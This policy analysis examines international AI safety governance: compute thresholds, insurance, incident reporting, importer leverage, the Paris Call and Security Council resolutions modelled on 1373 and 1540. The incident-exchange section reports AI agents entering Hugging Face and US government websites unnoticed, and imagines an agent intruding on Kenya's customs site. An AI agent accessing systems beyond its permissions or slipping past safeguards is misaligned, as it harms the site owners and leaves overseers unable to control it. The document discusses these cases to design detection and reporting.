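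For the protocol, Waslekar suggested at the launch that countries treat a model as high-risk if its training took more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations. Officials can estimate this number before anyone has tested the model. But the top of the range is ten times the bottom, and any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take only about 10²⁵ in 2028, well below the threshold. The coalition would therefore have to lower the threshold regularly or, better, combine it with tests of what a model can do.

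The insurance facility is the most original of the five ideas. Insurers would demand good safety practice before they covered a high-risk system, and careful developers would pay lower premiums. This works well for fires and car accidents, where insurers have long records of losses and can afford to pay for them. For extreme risks, insurers have no such records and could not afford to cover the losses.

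Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. An insurer with $20 billion of capital can't pay out more than that, so its expected loss is only $2 million a year, and competition would push the premium towards that figure. The developer would then pay about one five-hundredth of the expected damage. Governments could promise to cover the rest, as many do for nuclear power plants, but then taxpayers carry the risk and the premium still doesn't reflect it. The facility could still improve safety if the governments behind it made strict testing a condition of cover, though most of the improvement would then come from the testing rule rather than the insurance itself.

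Two-key approval takes its name from missile launches, which require two officers to act together. Its value depends on whether the second key-holder knows anything that the first does not. A developer that wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models and an independent reviewer that misses 20% would together let through 2% if their errors were unrelated. If the reviewer relies on the developer's tests, the two will tend to miss the same models, and the figure could be as high as 10%.

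The rule also applies only to release, so it would not cover what a developer does with a model inside the company. For example, when agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, OpenAI was still evaluating them.

### One incident, step by step

The exchange is the pillar closest to what the 22 leaders asked for. It would collect near misses, safety failures, newly found vulnerabilities and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

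It would have to handle cases like one in mid-2026, when OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this in September but had not noticed the intrusion at the time. Suppose that Kenya and its partners have set up an exchange, and a similar agent, run by an American company, enters the website of Kenya's customs service.

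The process can't start until someone detects the intrusion. The developer's logs may record every step, but nobody may be reading them, and Kenyan officials may see only another visitor to the site. If both miss the intrusion, a legal duty to report it would not help, because they can't report what they haven't noticed.

If the developer does notice, it has to classify the event. The WHO's International Health Regulations offer a possible model. They require a government to ask four questions about an outbreak: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. Two positive answers oblige the government to notify the WHO. For AI, the questions might be:

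- Did the system act outside its permissions?
- Did it get past a safeguard?
- Could other models do the same?
- Could a repeat cause harm that nobody could undo?

The customs case would probably qualify on the first and third questions, even if the agent changed nothing. But under a voluntary scheme the developer answers the questions about itself. Its staff could describe the same event as a loss of control or as a badly configured tool, and they would have good reason to choose the milder description.

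The next step is notification. The health regulations give governments 24 hours after they have assessed an event. An AI company would presumably tell an official contact in its home country, who would alert the exchange. American companies lack this link to an official contact. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment that leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen points out that it names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but to European authorities, so Kenya would learn of them only if those authorities were allowed to pass the reports on.

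The company could still write to the exchange directly, but it would risk lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity, while a rival that kept quiet would risk nothing unless somebody found out. American aviation shows how to change these incentives. Pilots send reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A coalition could offer similar protection, though only against penalties that its own members control.

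It could also accept reports from employees, outside researchers and victims, so Kenya would not have to wait for the company. The WHO has been allowed to use unofficial sources in this way since 2007, and can ask a government to confirm or deny what it has heard.

For the joint response, cyber agencies in the other member countries would search their own systems for the same traces. Testing institutes would try to reproduce the behaviour, which would require access to the agent. The developer would suspend the agent or narrow its permissions, and other developers would check whether their agents could behave the same way. No member could order an American company to take part, and the United States is pursuing its own arrangement with China on AI incidents.

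An invented example illustrates how much each weakness matters. Suppose developers notice 60 of 100 serious incidents, correctly classify 70% of those, and report half of the ones they classify correctly.

| Change | Noticed | Correctly classified | Reported | Incidents that reach the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% | 50% | 21 |
| Shared definitions | 60% | 90% | 50% | 27 |
| Better monitoring | 90% | 70% | 50% | 32 |
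| A legal duty to report | 60% | 70% | 90% | 38 |
| All three | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73 |

On these numbers, a legal duty helps more than any other single change, but more than 60 incidents would still go unreported. A coalition can work on definitions and monitoring without waiting for the Security Council or a treaty.

A voluntary register can also mislead its readers. If one company has ten incidents and reports nine, while another has twenty and reports two, the more dangerous company looks safer. Governments that used the register to choose suppliers would penalize companies for reporting honestly.

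Sharing everything with everyone would also be a mistake, because a report on how testers got a model to design a toxin is itself dangerous. The coalition might tell all members that a test had found such a weakness and which kinds of model it affected, but show the method only to a few specialists.

### Can importing states press developers?

Waslekar's team thinks countries without frontier developers have more power than they realise. Most AI rules apply to the companies that build models, so those rules depend on the few governments with jurisdiction over the companies. Under what the team calls "demand-side governance", importing countries would set conditions for any AI system used in their markets, such as certification, risk assessments, insurance or rules for public purchasing. Developers would have to comply to reach customers in those countries.

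There is some evidence that a country can change an American AI company's behaviour without help from Washington. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. However, these changes cost OpenAI little and were made for Italian users.

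The EU's AI Act is a stronger tool because it applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, which is $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion. Most of the leading American developers signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, but Meta refused.

Extreme risks are a harder test of the claim. Suppose the same company earns $4 billion of its $40 billion in coalition countries, and those countries require three months of independent testing before a model goes on sale. Delaying the release only there would postpone at most $1 billion of sales, while delaying it everywhere would postpone up to $10 billion, so the company will probably release the model elsewhere first. The testing then protects customers in the coalition from a faulty product, but a criminal abroad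 can use the untested model to attack them, and a pathogen designed with it can still cross their borders.

Importing states would do better to set conditions on how a company behaves worldwide. For example, members could refuse public contracts to any developer that does not report serious incidents in all its models, including unreleased ones. If reporting costs $20 million a year and the contracts are worth $400 million, most companies would agree. Members should penalize companies only for hiding incidents, because penalizing the incidents themselves would encourage companies to hide them. South Africa, for example, could put this clause in a contract for hospital software, and it would be much more effective if Canada, Germany and Singapore used it too.

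Buyers can make such demands only while someone is willing and allowed to sell to them. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. At the G7 summit the following week, President Macron welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but criticised the measure as a "strictly nationalist" reaction, SecurityWeek reports. Procurement rules give foreign buyers no leverage over a product they can't buy. The rules also have little effect on open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. A ministry can decline to use such a model, but that won't stop the people most likely to misuse it.

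Speakers at the Geneva launch also suggested bargaining with minerals. At the General Assembly, the Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister and South Africa's foreign minister linked AI to their countries' minerals. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that South Africa wanted more processing and technological development in Africa. Governments that hope to attract investment with their minerals are unlikely to withhold cobalt over a dispute about model testing.

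The coalition's leverage is therefore strongest when it makes inexpensive demands of companies that already want its business. It works well for supporting an incident exchange, but poorly for stopping a dangerous model that a company and its home government are determined to release.

### The gatekeeping objection

Many governments outside the coalition worry more about being shut out of AI than about having too much of it. Pakistan's deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that his country took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies control access to the technology.

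Others were blunter. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

The American ban in June shows that the fear is reasonable. Washington restricted access on safety grounds, and foreigners had no say. India has long made the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, calling the treaty's exception for five nuclear powers discriminatory.

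Some of the Compact's pillars could unintentionally have a similar effect. If insurance and outside review cost $50 million per model, a company with $40 billion in revenue would pay about 0.1% of its revenue, while a new developer with $100 million would pay half. Incumbents might therefore welcome such a rule.

Part of the coalition's reply is in the text of the Call, where the leaders promise to address the risks "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and ask that every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenya and South Africa signed it. At Bridgetown, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, since a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). Participants there also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors,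 the chips that run most AI systems, to give countries a basic level of computing power.

This answers only part of the objection. Dar was concerned about control over access to the technology, and the coalition is offering help with testing it. A basic pool of processors would let researchers in Lahore or Lagos evaluate a model and adapt it to local languages, but not train a frontier model.

A more convincing reply would be to give countries outside the coalition a share in setting the thresholds, and to exempt small developers whose models are far below them. The exemption would have to depend on a model's capability rather than its country's income, which is irrelevant to how dangerous the model is. A frontier model from a poor country would therefore need the same tests as one from California. The coalition could also promise that models which pass its tests will be available to everyone,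 but it would need the consent of the governments that control exports to keep that promise.

### The companies' Paris Call

The Finnish-Norwegian coalition has many governments but few developers. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Macron's government organised, has more developers and fewer governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four research or civil-society groups that signed on 9 November. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, all of which supported the earlier Call. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

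Google, Meta and China did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

The Paris text is more specific than the September one. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse in cyberattacks or weapons and loss of control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing methods and results. Companies also promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Macron named better sharing of alerts after serious incidents as one of three priorities.

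The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that it contains no shared risk limits. Without them, two companies could run the same test of whether a model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory task, and both could find that the success rate rises from 5% to 15%. One could then cancel the release while the other went ahead, and both would have honoured their reporting commitment if they published the result in the agreed format.

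Defenders can answer that nobody could negotiate a limit of, say, 10% until companies measured the same thing in the same way, and that OpenAI or Anthropic might not have signed a text that set limits. This is the stepping-stone argument again, and it is fairly persuasive here because evaluators lack comparable results. But it won't satisfy campaigners who wanted governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026.

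The commitment to accountability has a less obvious weakness in that it relies on "competent national authorities" to set or recognise the rigorous standards that signatories promise to meet, and to oversee their compliance. For American companies, the most important authorities are in Washington, where the September commitment left the companies' own boards in charge of audits. The promise would mean more if France, Canada and the other four governments jointly recognised one set of standards and applied it to every developer that sells to them.

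They could try this on a small scale with the repository. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral published results from the same loss-of-control test before the next big AI summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, governments could compare the three companies' models directly. CeSIA's criticism would seem right if the repository contained only tests that each company had picked itself.

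## How can a Security Council resolution make parts of a framework binding?

The UN Security Council can bind all UN members in one vote, without ratification, provided that no permanent member vetoes the text. This includes governments that decline to join a coalition and so are not bound by its register or testing standard. Most of the Council's binding decisions concern a particular country or war, but it wrote general rules for all states on terrorism in 2001 and on weapons of mass destruction in 2004. Lawyers call these texts legislative resolutions, and they are the main precedents for making part of an AI framework binding before a treaty exists.

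### Four articles of the Charter

A binding resolution normally rests on four articles of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 39, the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then allows it to choose measures that do not involve armed force. Article 25 obliges member states to carry out its decisions. Under Article 103, a state's duties under the Charter prevail over conflicting duties under other treaties.

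Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) point out in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that the Council seldom names the article it is using. It usually describes the threat in the preamble, adds the words "Acting under Chapter VII", and sets out the duties in numbered paragraphs.

Article 41 lists measures such as cutting off trade, transport and diplomatic relations, but only as examples. In 1993 the Council used its Chapter VII powers to create a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia. The court's first defendant, Duško Tadić, objected that the Charter does not mention creating a court, but the judges held that Article 41 was broad enough to allow it. A Council order requiring states to pass laws on AI would depend on the same broad reading.

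Article 103 mattered after the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The United States and Britain wanted Libya to hand over two suspects, but Libya relied on an aviation treaty that lets a state try such suspects in its own courts. In March 1992 the Council ordered Libya to comply. Two weeks later the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, refused Libya's request for protection because the Council's order appeared to prevail over the treaty. With AI, the competing commitment is more likely to be a trade agreement, which a government could not cite as a reason to export a model that the Council had told it to control.

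Even a binding resolution applies to governments, not directly to companies. An American or Chinese developer would have no new duties until its own country changed its laws or licences. Chapter VII also does not by itself allow anyone to use force against a state that disobeys. The Council has to permit that explicitly, often by authorising "all necessary means". A government that ignores a legislative resolution will mostly face questions from a committee.

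### How to tell a duty from an appeal

A paragraph's verb is the first clue to whether it is binding. "Decides that all States shall" normally creates a duty, while "calls upon", "urges" and "encourages" normally do not. The best guidance on doubtful cases comes from a dispute over Namibia.

South Africa had governed Namibia under a mandate from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966 but had no power to make South Africa leave. In January 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and "called upon" all states to avoid dealings with its government that were inconsistent with that declaration. South Africa stayed, so the Council asked the ICJ what the legal consequences were for other states.

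In *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971), the ICJ found that Article 25 covers more than enforcement measures under Chapter VII, rejecting an argument by South Africa's defenders. The article refers to the Council's decisions in general and is not part of Chapter VII. Other articles already make enforcement measures binding, so Article 25 would add nothing if it covered only those measures.

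Another argument was that the Council's language was too soft to create duties. The judges replied that this depends in each case on the terms of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions it invokes, and any other circumstances that help to establish its legal effect. They held that the paragraph beginning "calls upon" bound all UN members, including those outside the Council and any that had voted against it. One reason was that an earlier resolution in the series had recalled states' obligations under Article 25.

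Four of the fifteen judges voted against this part of the opinion. One of them, Gerald Fitzmaurice of Britain, warned that it is all too easy to present a controversial situation as a remote threat to peace. The opinion is advisory, and governments still disagree about how widely it applies. Drafters who want a clear duty therefore write "decides" and cite Chapter VII.

States can bargain over the verb in a resolution. In a 2010 resolution, the Council decided that Iran "shall not" work on ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons. The 2015 resolution that replaced it only "called upon" Iran not to. Iran kept testing missiles, and Western governments complained that the tests were "inconsistent with" the new resolution, which was weaker than calling them a violation.

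### Resolution 1373: a treaty's duties without the treaty

In December 1999 the General Assembly adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism. It required its parties to criminalize raising money for attacks, freeze such money, and prosecute or extradite suspects. The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, but by 11 September 2001 only Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan had ratified it.

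On the night of 28 September, the Council imposed much of the convention's content on every UN member by unanimous vote, in a meeting that lasted three minutes (UN, 2001). Resolution 1373 required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets without delay. It went beyond the convention by also requiring them to deny terrorists safe haven, control their borders, warn one another of attacks and help with one another's investigations. The Council set up a committee of all fifteen of its members to monitor states' progress, and asked for first reports within 90 days.

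The resolution "calls upon" states to join the convention but does not order them to. The Council took the parts of the treaty that governments could start on at once and left out many of its legal rules. An IMF comparison lists the crime of financing terrorism and the freezing of assets under both texts, but lists the liability of companies, the exclusion of political excuses and the rules on which country's courts may hear a case only under the convention.

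Ratifications then came quickly. The dates in Verdragenbank's *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, give these totals:

| Date | States and other parties that had joined |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2001 | 4 |
| End of 2001 | 16 |
| End of 2002 | 64 |
| End of 2003 | 107 |
| End of 2004 | 132 |
| July 2026 | 190 |

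The convention gained about one new party every five months in its first 20 months, then four a month in the 15 months after the resolution. It entered into force in April 2002.

The attacks would have led states to commit to the convention faster even without the resolution. Seven states, including Belgium, Indonesia and Türkiye, signed it after the attacks but before the Council voted. More than 40 signed in one week in November, when leaders were in New York for the General Assembly's postponed annual debate. UN News' *New ratification paves way for entry into force of key UN anti-terror treaty* quotes a UN spokesman who mentioned both the attacks and the resolution.

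Finance ministries also applied pressure through the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In October 2001 it told countries to ratify the convention. It can also put countries on a blacklist that makes banks wary of them. Iran joined the convention only in October 2025, while trying to get off that list.

Still, the resolution itself probably encouraged ratification, because a government that already had to pass a law against terrorist financing gave up little more by joining the treaty.

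The Council drafted Resolution 1373 so quickly that it left terrorism undefined. Each government could decide whom to treat as a terrorist, and some included their peaceful opponents. UN News' *UN treaty to curb financing for terrorism comes into force* gives the convention's definition, which covers acts meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or compel a government. The Council offered a partial definition only in 2004. A resolution that told states to suppress "extreme AI risks" without defining them would invite the same abuse.

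States complied well on paper, and by mid-2003 every UN member had sent the committee a report. Its first chairman, the British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, helped governments that fell short, rather than condemning them, by putting them in touch with advisers on customs, policing and legal drafting.

### Resolution 1540: laws against private weapons of mass destruction

The main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons deal chiefly with states. By early 2004 this was clearly a gap, because the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network that sold nuclear technology abroad. The United States and Britain drafted a resolution, agreed on a text with the other permanent members, and then showed it to the rest of the Council.

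This took months, and on 22 April 2004 the Council took the unusual step of holding an open meeting, where more than 30 governments from outside the Council commented on the draft. Pakistan feared that the promise to combat threats "by all means" might be used to justify an attack. Britain answered that any enforcement would need a new decision. The drafters had already dropped a passage on stopping suspect ships by force after China and others objected. They made only a few changes after the open meeting, and the Council adopted the text unanimously on 28 April.

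The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) sets out three main duties:

- States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them.
- They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use these weapons, or to help or finance anyone who tries.
- They must have controls to stop the weapons and related materials from spreading. This includes keeping account of such items, guarding them, policing borders and controlling exports.

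The Acronym Institute, a disarmament think tank, treats the three paragraphs containing these duties as legally binding and the rest as politically binding. That is the natural reading, although the Namibia opinion leaves room to argue that some of the rest is legally binding too, such as the call for a first report within six months. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that "non-State actor" covers ordinary companies as well as terrorists.

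The Council gave its monitoring committee a two-year mandate and has kept renewing it. The latest extension runs to 30 November 2032, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022). States' duties under the resolution, however, have no end date.

By April 2006, 129 states had sent the committee a first report. The figure is now 185 of 193, and 157 states have named an official as a point of contact, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. In June 2024 the committee wrote to the eight states that had not reported, but UN officials still gave the total as 185 in 2025.

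A report shows only that a government has described its laws, so the laws themselves are a better measure. Six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, have export-control legislation, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office. The other five have none, 22 years after the Council told them to control exports. According to the UN's record, the ambassador who chaired the committee told the Council in August 2025 that states had made considerable progress but that full implementation "remains a long-term task".

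The committee works by consensus, so one member can hold up almost anything. In 2025 its members rejected six revisions of a yearly work programme. In 2026 they accepted the first draft, partly because the British officials who prepared it left out contentious subjects. In March 2026 the committee had no appointed chair, and only six of its nine expert posts were filled. The United States wants the experts to have more freedom, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly. American officials complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

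Resolution 1540 gave every government a legal duty far sooner than a treaty could have. But nobody inspects laboratories or borders under it, and the committee's nine experts would be too few to do so even if the Council authorized it. By December 2027, the committee is due to finish a full review of how states have carried out the resolution.

### Syria, Iran and Ebola

The Council has also used narrower resolutions to support a treaty or a political deal. After a nerve-gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 27 September, the convention's executive body set a timetable for destroying Syria's weapons, and the Council adopted Resolution 2118 the same night, obliging Syria to keep to it. The Council threatened Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply, but did not cite Chapter VII as the resolution's legal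 basis. The resolution used the word "decides" and recalled Article 25, which is enough to make it binding under the Namibia test.

By mid-2014 Syria had given up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It had also hidden part of its programme, and investigators later blamed its forces for further attacks. In 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions that other members proposed in response. The binding resolution sped up disarmament, but the Council could not agree to impose the measures it had threatened.

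Resolution 2231 of July 2015 gave legal force to parts of the nuclear deal with Iran, which was a political agreement and not a treaty. The Council lifted earlier sanctions in return for steps Iran took under the deal. Under an unusual safeguard, the sanctions would return 30 days after a country in the deal complained that Iran was seriously failing to comply, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, but none could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

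The United States left the deal in 2018. France, Germany and Britain used the safeguard in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China deny that this was lawful. A similar clause could help with AI. The permanent members could agree in advance that a restriction would return automatically if a state breaks its promises.

Resolution 2177 of September 2014, by contrast, imposed no duties on states. The Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, but a threat finding does not create duties unless the Council also sets some. Although more than 130 governments sponsored the text, the Council did not act under Chapter VII and only called on states to send help and lift travel restrictions.

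### Did treaties follow?

Resolution 1373 supported an existing treaty that most states had neglected, and Resolution 2118 helped carry out one that Syria had just joined. In Iran's case, the Council's resolution took the place of a treaty that the US Senate would probably have rejected.

Resolution 1540 has so far been a substitute for a treaty too. At the open meeting in April 2004, some governments said a treaty would be more appropriate and suggested starting talks, but no general treaty on non-state actors and weapons of mass destruction followed. States adopted a convention on nuclear terrorism in April 2005 and a protocol on shipping weapons of mass destruction that October, but talks on both had begun before the resolution.

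A resolution can lead to a new treaty, at least within one region. In September 2014 the Security Council ordered all states to make it a crime to travel abroad to join a terrorist group. Eight months later, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 members, adopted a protocol to define this duty in common terms.

Once a resolution has imposed the most urgent duties, governments have less reason to spend years negotiating the rest. That might explain why no treaty followed Resolution 1540, but there is no way to know whether governments would have agreed on one without the resolution.

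The financing convention suggests that it may be better to negotiate the treaty before the resolution, rather than after it as in the usual staged framework. The Council was able to act within 17 days partly because diplomats had already negotiated definitions and duties for a treaty, though hardly any states had joined it. If a coalition on AI had a complete draft treaty ready before a serious accident, the Council could impose the draft's most urgent paragraphs within weeks. Governments could then ratify the full text, which would be easier because part of it would already bind them.

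### May the Council legislate?

In 2001 the Council imposed many of the financing convention's duties on governments that had not joined it. Defenders argue that these governments consented in advance when they joined the UN and accepted Article 25. Critics answer that the governments agreed to a body that would deal with crises, not to a fifteen-member legislature. India raised this concern in 2004, asking, "But who will monitor the monitors?" It accepted that the matter was urgent but feared that the Council would upset the balance of power with the General Assembly.

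Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, welcomed the new practice in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002). He thought treaty-making had become too slow for some urgent problems, and that the Council could strengthen the UN if it used this tool prudently. Matthew Happold disagreed in *Security Council Resolution 1373 and the Constitution of the United Nations* (2003). He argued that the Charter empowers the Council to respond to particular situations, so the Council exceeded its powers when it set general duties with no end date.

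Stefan Talmon took a middle position in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005). He accepted that the Council may legislate, but only to keep the peace, and the duties it imposes must be proportionate to the threat and broadly reflect what UN members are willing to accept.

The Charter's text does not settle the matter. Article 39 refers to the "existence" of a threat, which supports Happold's view if that word means an identifiable situation. But the article also says "any threat", and the Council has applied it to civil wars, terrorism and an epidemic.

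States' behaviour since then supports Talmon's view. Many governments have reported under both resolutions, and the Council has repeatedly renewed the 1540 committee. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst thought in 2004 that the test would be whether states continued to accept such resolutions as binding and carry them out. By that standard, the two resolutions have become lawful enough in practice. The Council legislated again in 2014, with its order on people who travel to join terrorist groups, but a few resolutions on terrorism and weapons do not establish a general power to legislate.

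A resolution on AI-enabled biological weapons would test the limits of Article 39 in another way, because it would rest largely on laboratory tests and forecasts. Resolution 1373 was general but followed an attack that had killed nearly 3,000 people. Resolution 1540 looked further ahead, but it came after a Japanese cult used nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001.

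Its sponsors could fairly argue that the threat is not new, since the Council already decided in 2004 that the spread of biological weapons threatens peace, and AI is another way of acquiring them. Loss of control over an AI system would be harder to treat as a threat to peace, because there might be no hostile group and no weapon. The Ebola resolution helps somewhat because it shows that a threat to peace need not involve hostile intent, but that outbreak had already killed more than 2,000 people by then. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from the Center on International Cooperation, lists the meaning of AI for Article 39 among five gaps in the Council's work and concludes that it remains underdeveloped.

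Courts are unlikely to settle quickly whether a resolution is valid. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that lawyers dispute whether any court can review the Council's decisions, and conclude that states must treat a resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice takes up a case. Regional and national courts can still obstruct the laws that carry it out. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down an EU measure that had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN sanctions list, because he had no proper chance to defend himself. An AI company whose government banned its model without a hearing could bring a similar case.

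### What Resolution 1540 already covers

The resolution's first two duties apply whatever tools a terrorist uses, including chatbots, which its drafters did not have in mind in 2004. The ban on providing "any form of support" means a state may not knowingly give a terrorist group an AI system to help it design a pathogen. States must also punish anyone who uses AI to develop a biological weapon or helps someone else do so.

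A company that releases a powerful model without testing it is a harder case. If a stranger later uses the model to make a weapon, the company has helped, but most criminal laws would hold it liable only if it knew what the stranger intended. Resolution 1540 does not require states to mandate tests or safeguards.

The third duty might fill part of this gap. It applies to "related materials", which include technology that could be used to design or produce the weapons, but only if that technology appears in "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or on national control lists. The Australia Group, an informal group of about 40 governments, lists some of the software that runs DNA-making machines. A general-purpose model that is good at biology would not normally be on any such list. In 2004 Pakistan also objected that nobody could impose the lists of closed groups on non-members.

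UN officials know that the resolution is dated. *New technologies and AI* (Punzi, 2024) examines the risks that the resolution's drafters did not foresee, and the UAE Mission to the UN told the Council in 2023 that terrorists' possible use of AI made the resolution more important. The UN's disarmament office has worked with British universities on the question since September 2025 (UNODA, *1540 TechHorizon Launched*, 2025). It is also looking for money to build an AI tool that would help customs officers recognise controlled goods, but none of these efforts adds to what states must do.

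### A model resolution

A new resolution could fill the gap without trying to govern AI as a whole. Its preamble would find that the use of AI by non-state actors to develop biological weapons threatens international peace and security, and would invoke Chapter VII. The operative paragraphs might run as follows:

| Paragraph | Draft content | Does Resolution 1540 already require it? |
|---|---|---|
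| 1 | *Decides* that all states shall refuse non-state actors any AI system or technical help for making biological weapons | Yes |
| 2 | *Decides* that all states shall make it a crime to use, adapt or supply an AI system knowingly for that purpose | Mostly, through its ban on developing such weapons and assisting those who do |
| 3 | *Decides* that all states shall require developers to test their most capable models for biological misuse, and to add effective safeguards, before they release a model or use it widely inside the company | No, unless the model is on a control list |
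| 4 | *Decides* that all states shall require sellers of made-to-order DNA, and of machines that make it, to check orders and customers | Only for listed items |
| 5 | *Decides* that all states shall report serious incidents to the 1540 committee within three days, leaving out details that would help an attacker | No |
| 6 | *Decides* to add AI and biology specialists to the committee's experts, and *invites* the UN's Scientific Panel on AI to advise each year on which models paragraph 3 should cover | No |
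| 7 | *Calls upon* states to help one another and to join the Biological Weapons Convention | Largely |
| 8 | *Decides* that nothing in the resolution changes the rights and duties of the convention's members, limits peaceful research or authorises force | Partly |
| 9 | *Decides* that paragraphs 3 to 5 end after five years, or earlier if a treaty with equivalent duties enters into force | No |

Paragraphs 1 and 2 mostly restate existing law, though they would remove any doubt that that law covers AI. Most of the change would come from paragraphs 3, 4 and 5.

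Paragraph 3 is the most ambitious. An annex would have to define "most capable" and "effective", and the Council would have to update the definitions. The definition of "effective" also determines how the paragraph applies to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train away its safeguards. Some of these models could not lawfully be released if testers must assume that users will do this, but the paragraph will do little about them if testers may ignore it. Only a few countries have companies that build frontier models, so a small number of competent regulators could do most of the work.

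Paragraph 4 would be useful whichever model an attacker used, because a design is harmless until someone makes the organism. But it needs enforcement in every country with a supplier. Suppose 30 countries have suppliers and six in eleven of them pass the necessary law, the same share as ASEAN members with export-control laws. About 14 countries would then have no such law, and an attacker could order from any of them. The Council would have to back this duty with money and legal advice, which it never fully did for Resolution 1540.

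Paragraph 5 would make the coalition's voluntary incident exchange mandatory. Unlike the coalition's exchange, it would send reports to a committee of all fifteen Council members, some of which are rivals in AI. Governments might therefore report as little as they could. It would be safer to send the committee a short notice and keep the technical details with a few specialists, as long as the specialists could ask questions without all fifteen members' approval.

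The end date in paragraph 9 addresses part of Happold's objection and leaves room for a treaty. It also allows any one permanent member to end the duties by vetoing renewal, whereas without an end date any one of them could keep the duties in force by vetoing repeal, even after the tests had become useless. A five-year term with a review after two years would be a reasonable compromise, since the annex could otherwise be obsolete long before the duties ended.

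The draft would not cover cyberattacks, AI systems that escape control, or states' own biological weapons programmes, which the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids but nobody inspects. Adding these would weaken the legal argument that the resolution only updates a threat finding from 2004.

A government could also act alone to extend the third duty of Resolution 1540 to AI, by putting dangerous models on its national control list. The United States did something similar in January 2025, when it placed export controls on the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the largest closed models. Four months later a new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

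## Would the Security Council adopt such a resolution?

In the near term, the Council is unlikely to adopt a resolution ordering states to test frontier AI, because the United States can veto it and its current government opposes global rules on AI. A narrower resolution about terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons has a better chance, since none of the five permanent members wants that to happen. Even this would be a large step for the Council, which has discussed AI since 2023 without adopting a resolution devoted to it.

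### Three years of meetings

| Date | Subject | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI in general; a British initiative and the Council's first formal meeting on the subject | No agreed text |
| December 2023 | AI, hate speech and disinformation; an informal meeting that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised | No agreed text |
| October 2024 | Scientific developments in general; a Swiss initiative | A statement in which all 15 members promised to consider such developments more systematically |
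| December 2024 | AI in general; an American initiative | No agreed text |
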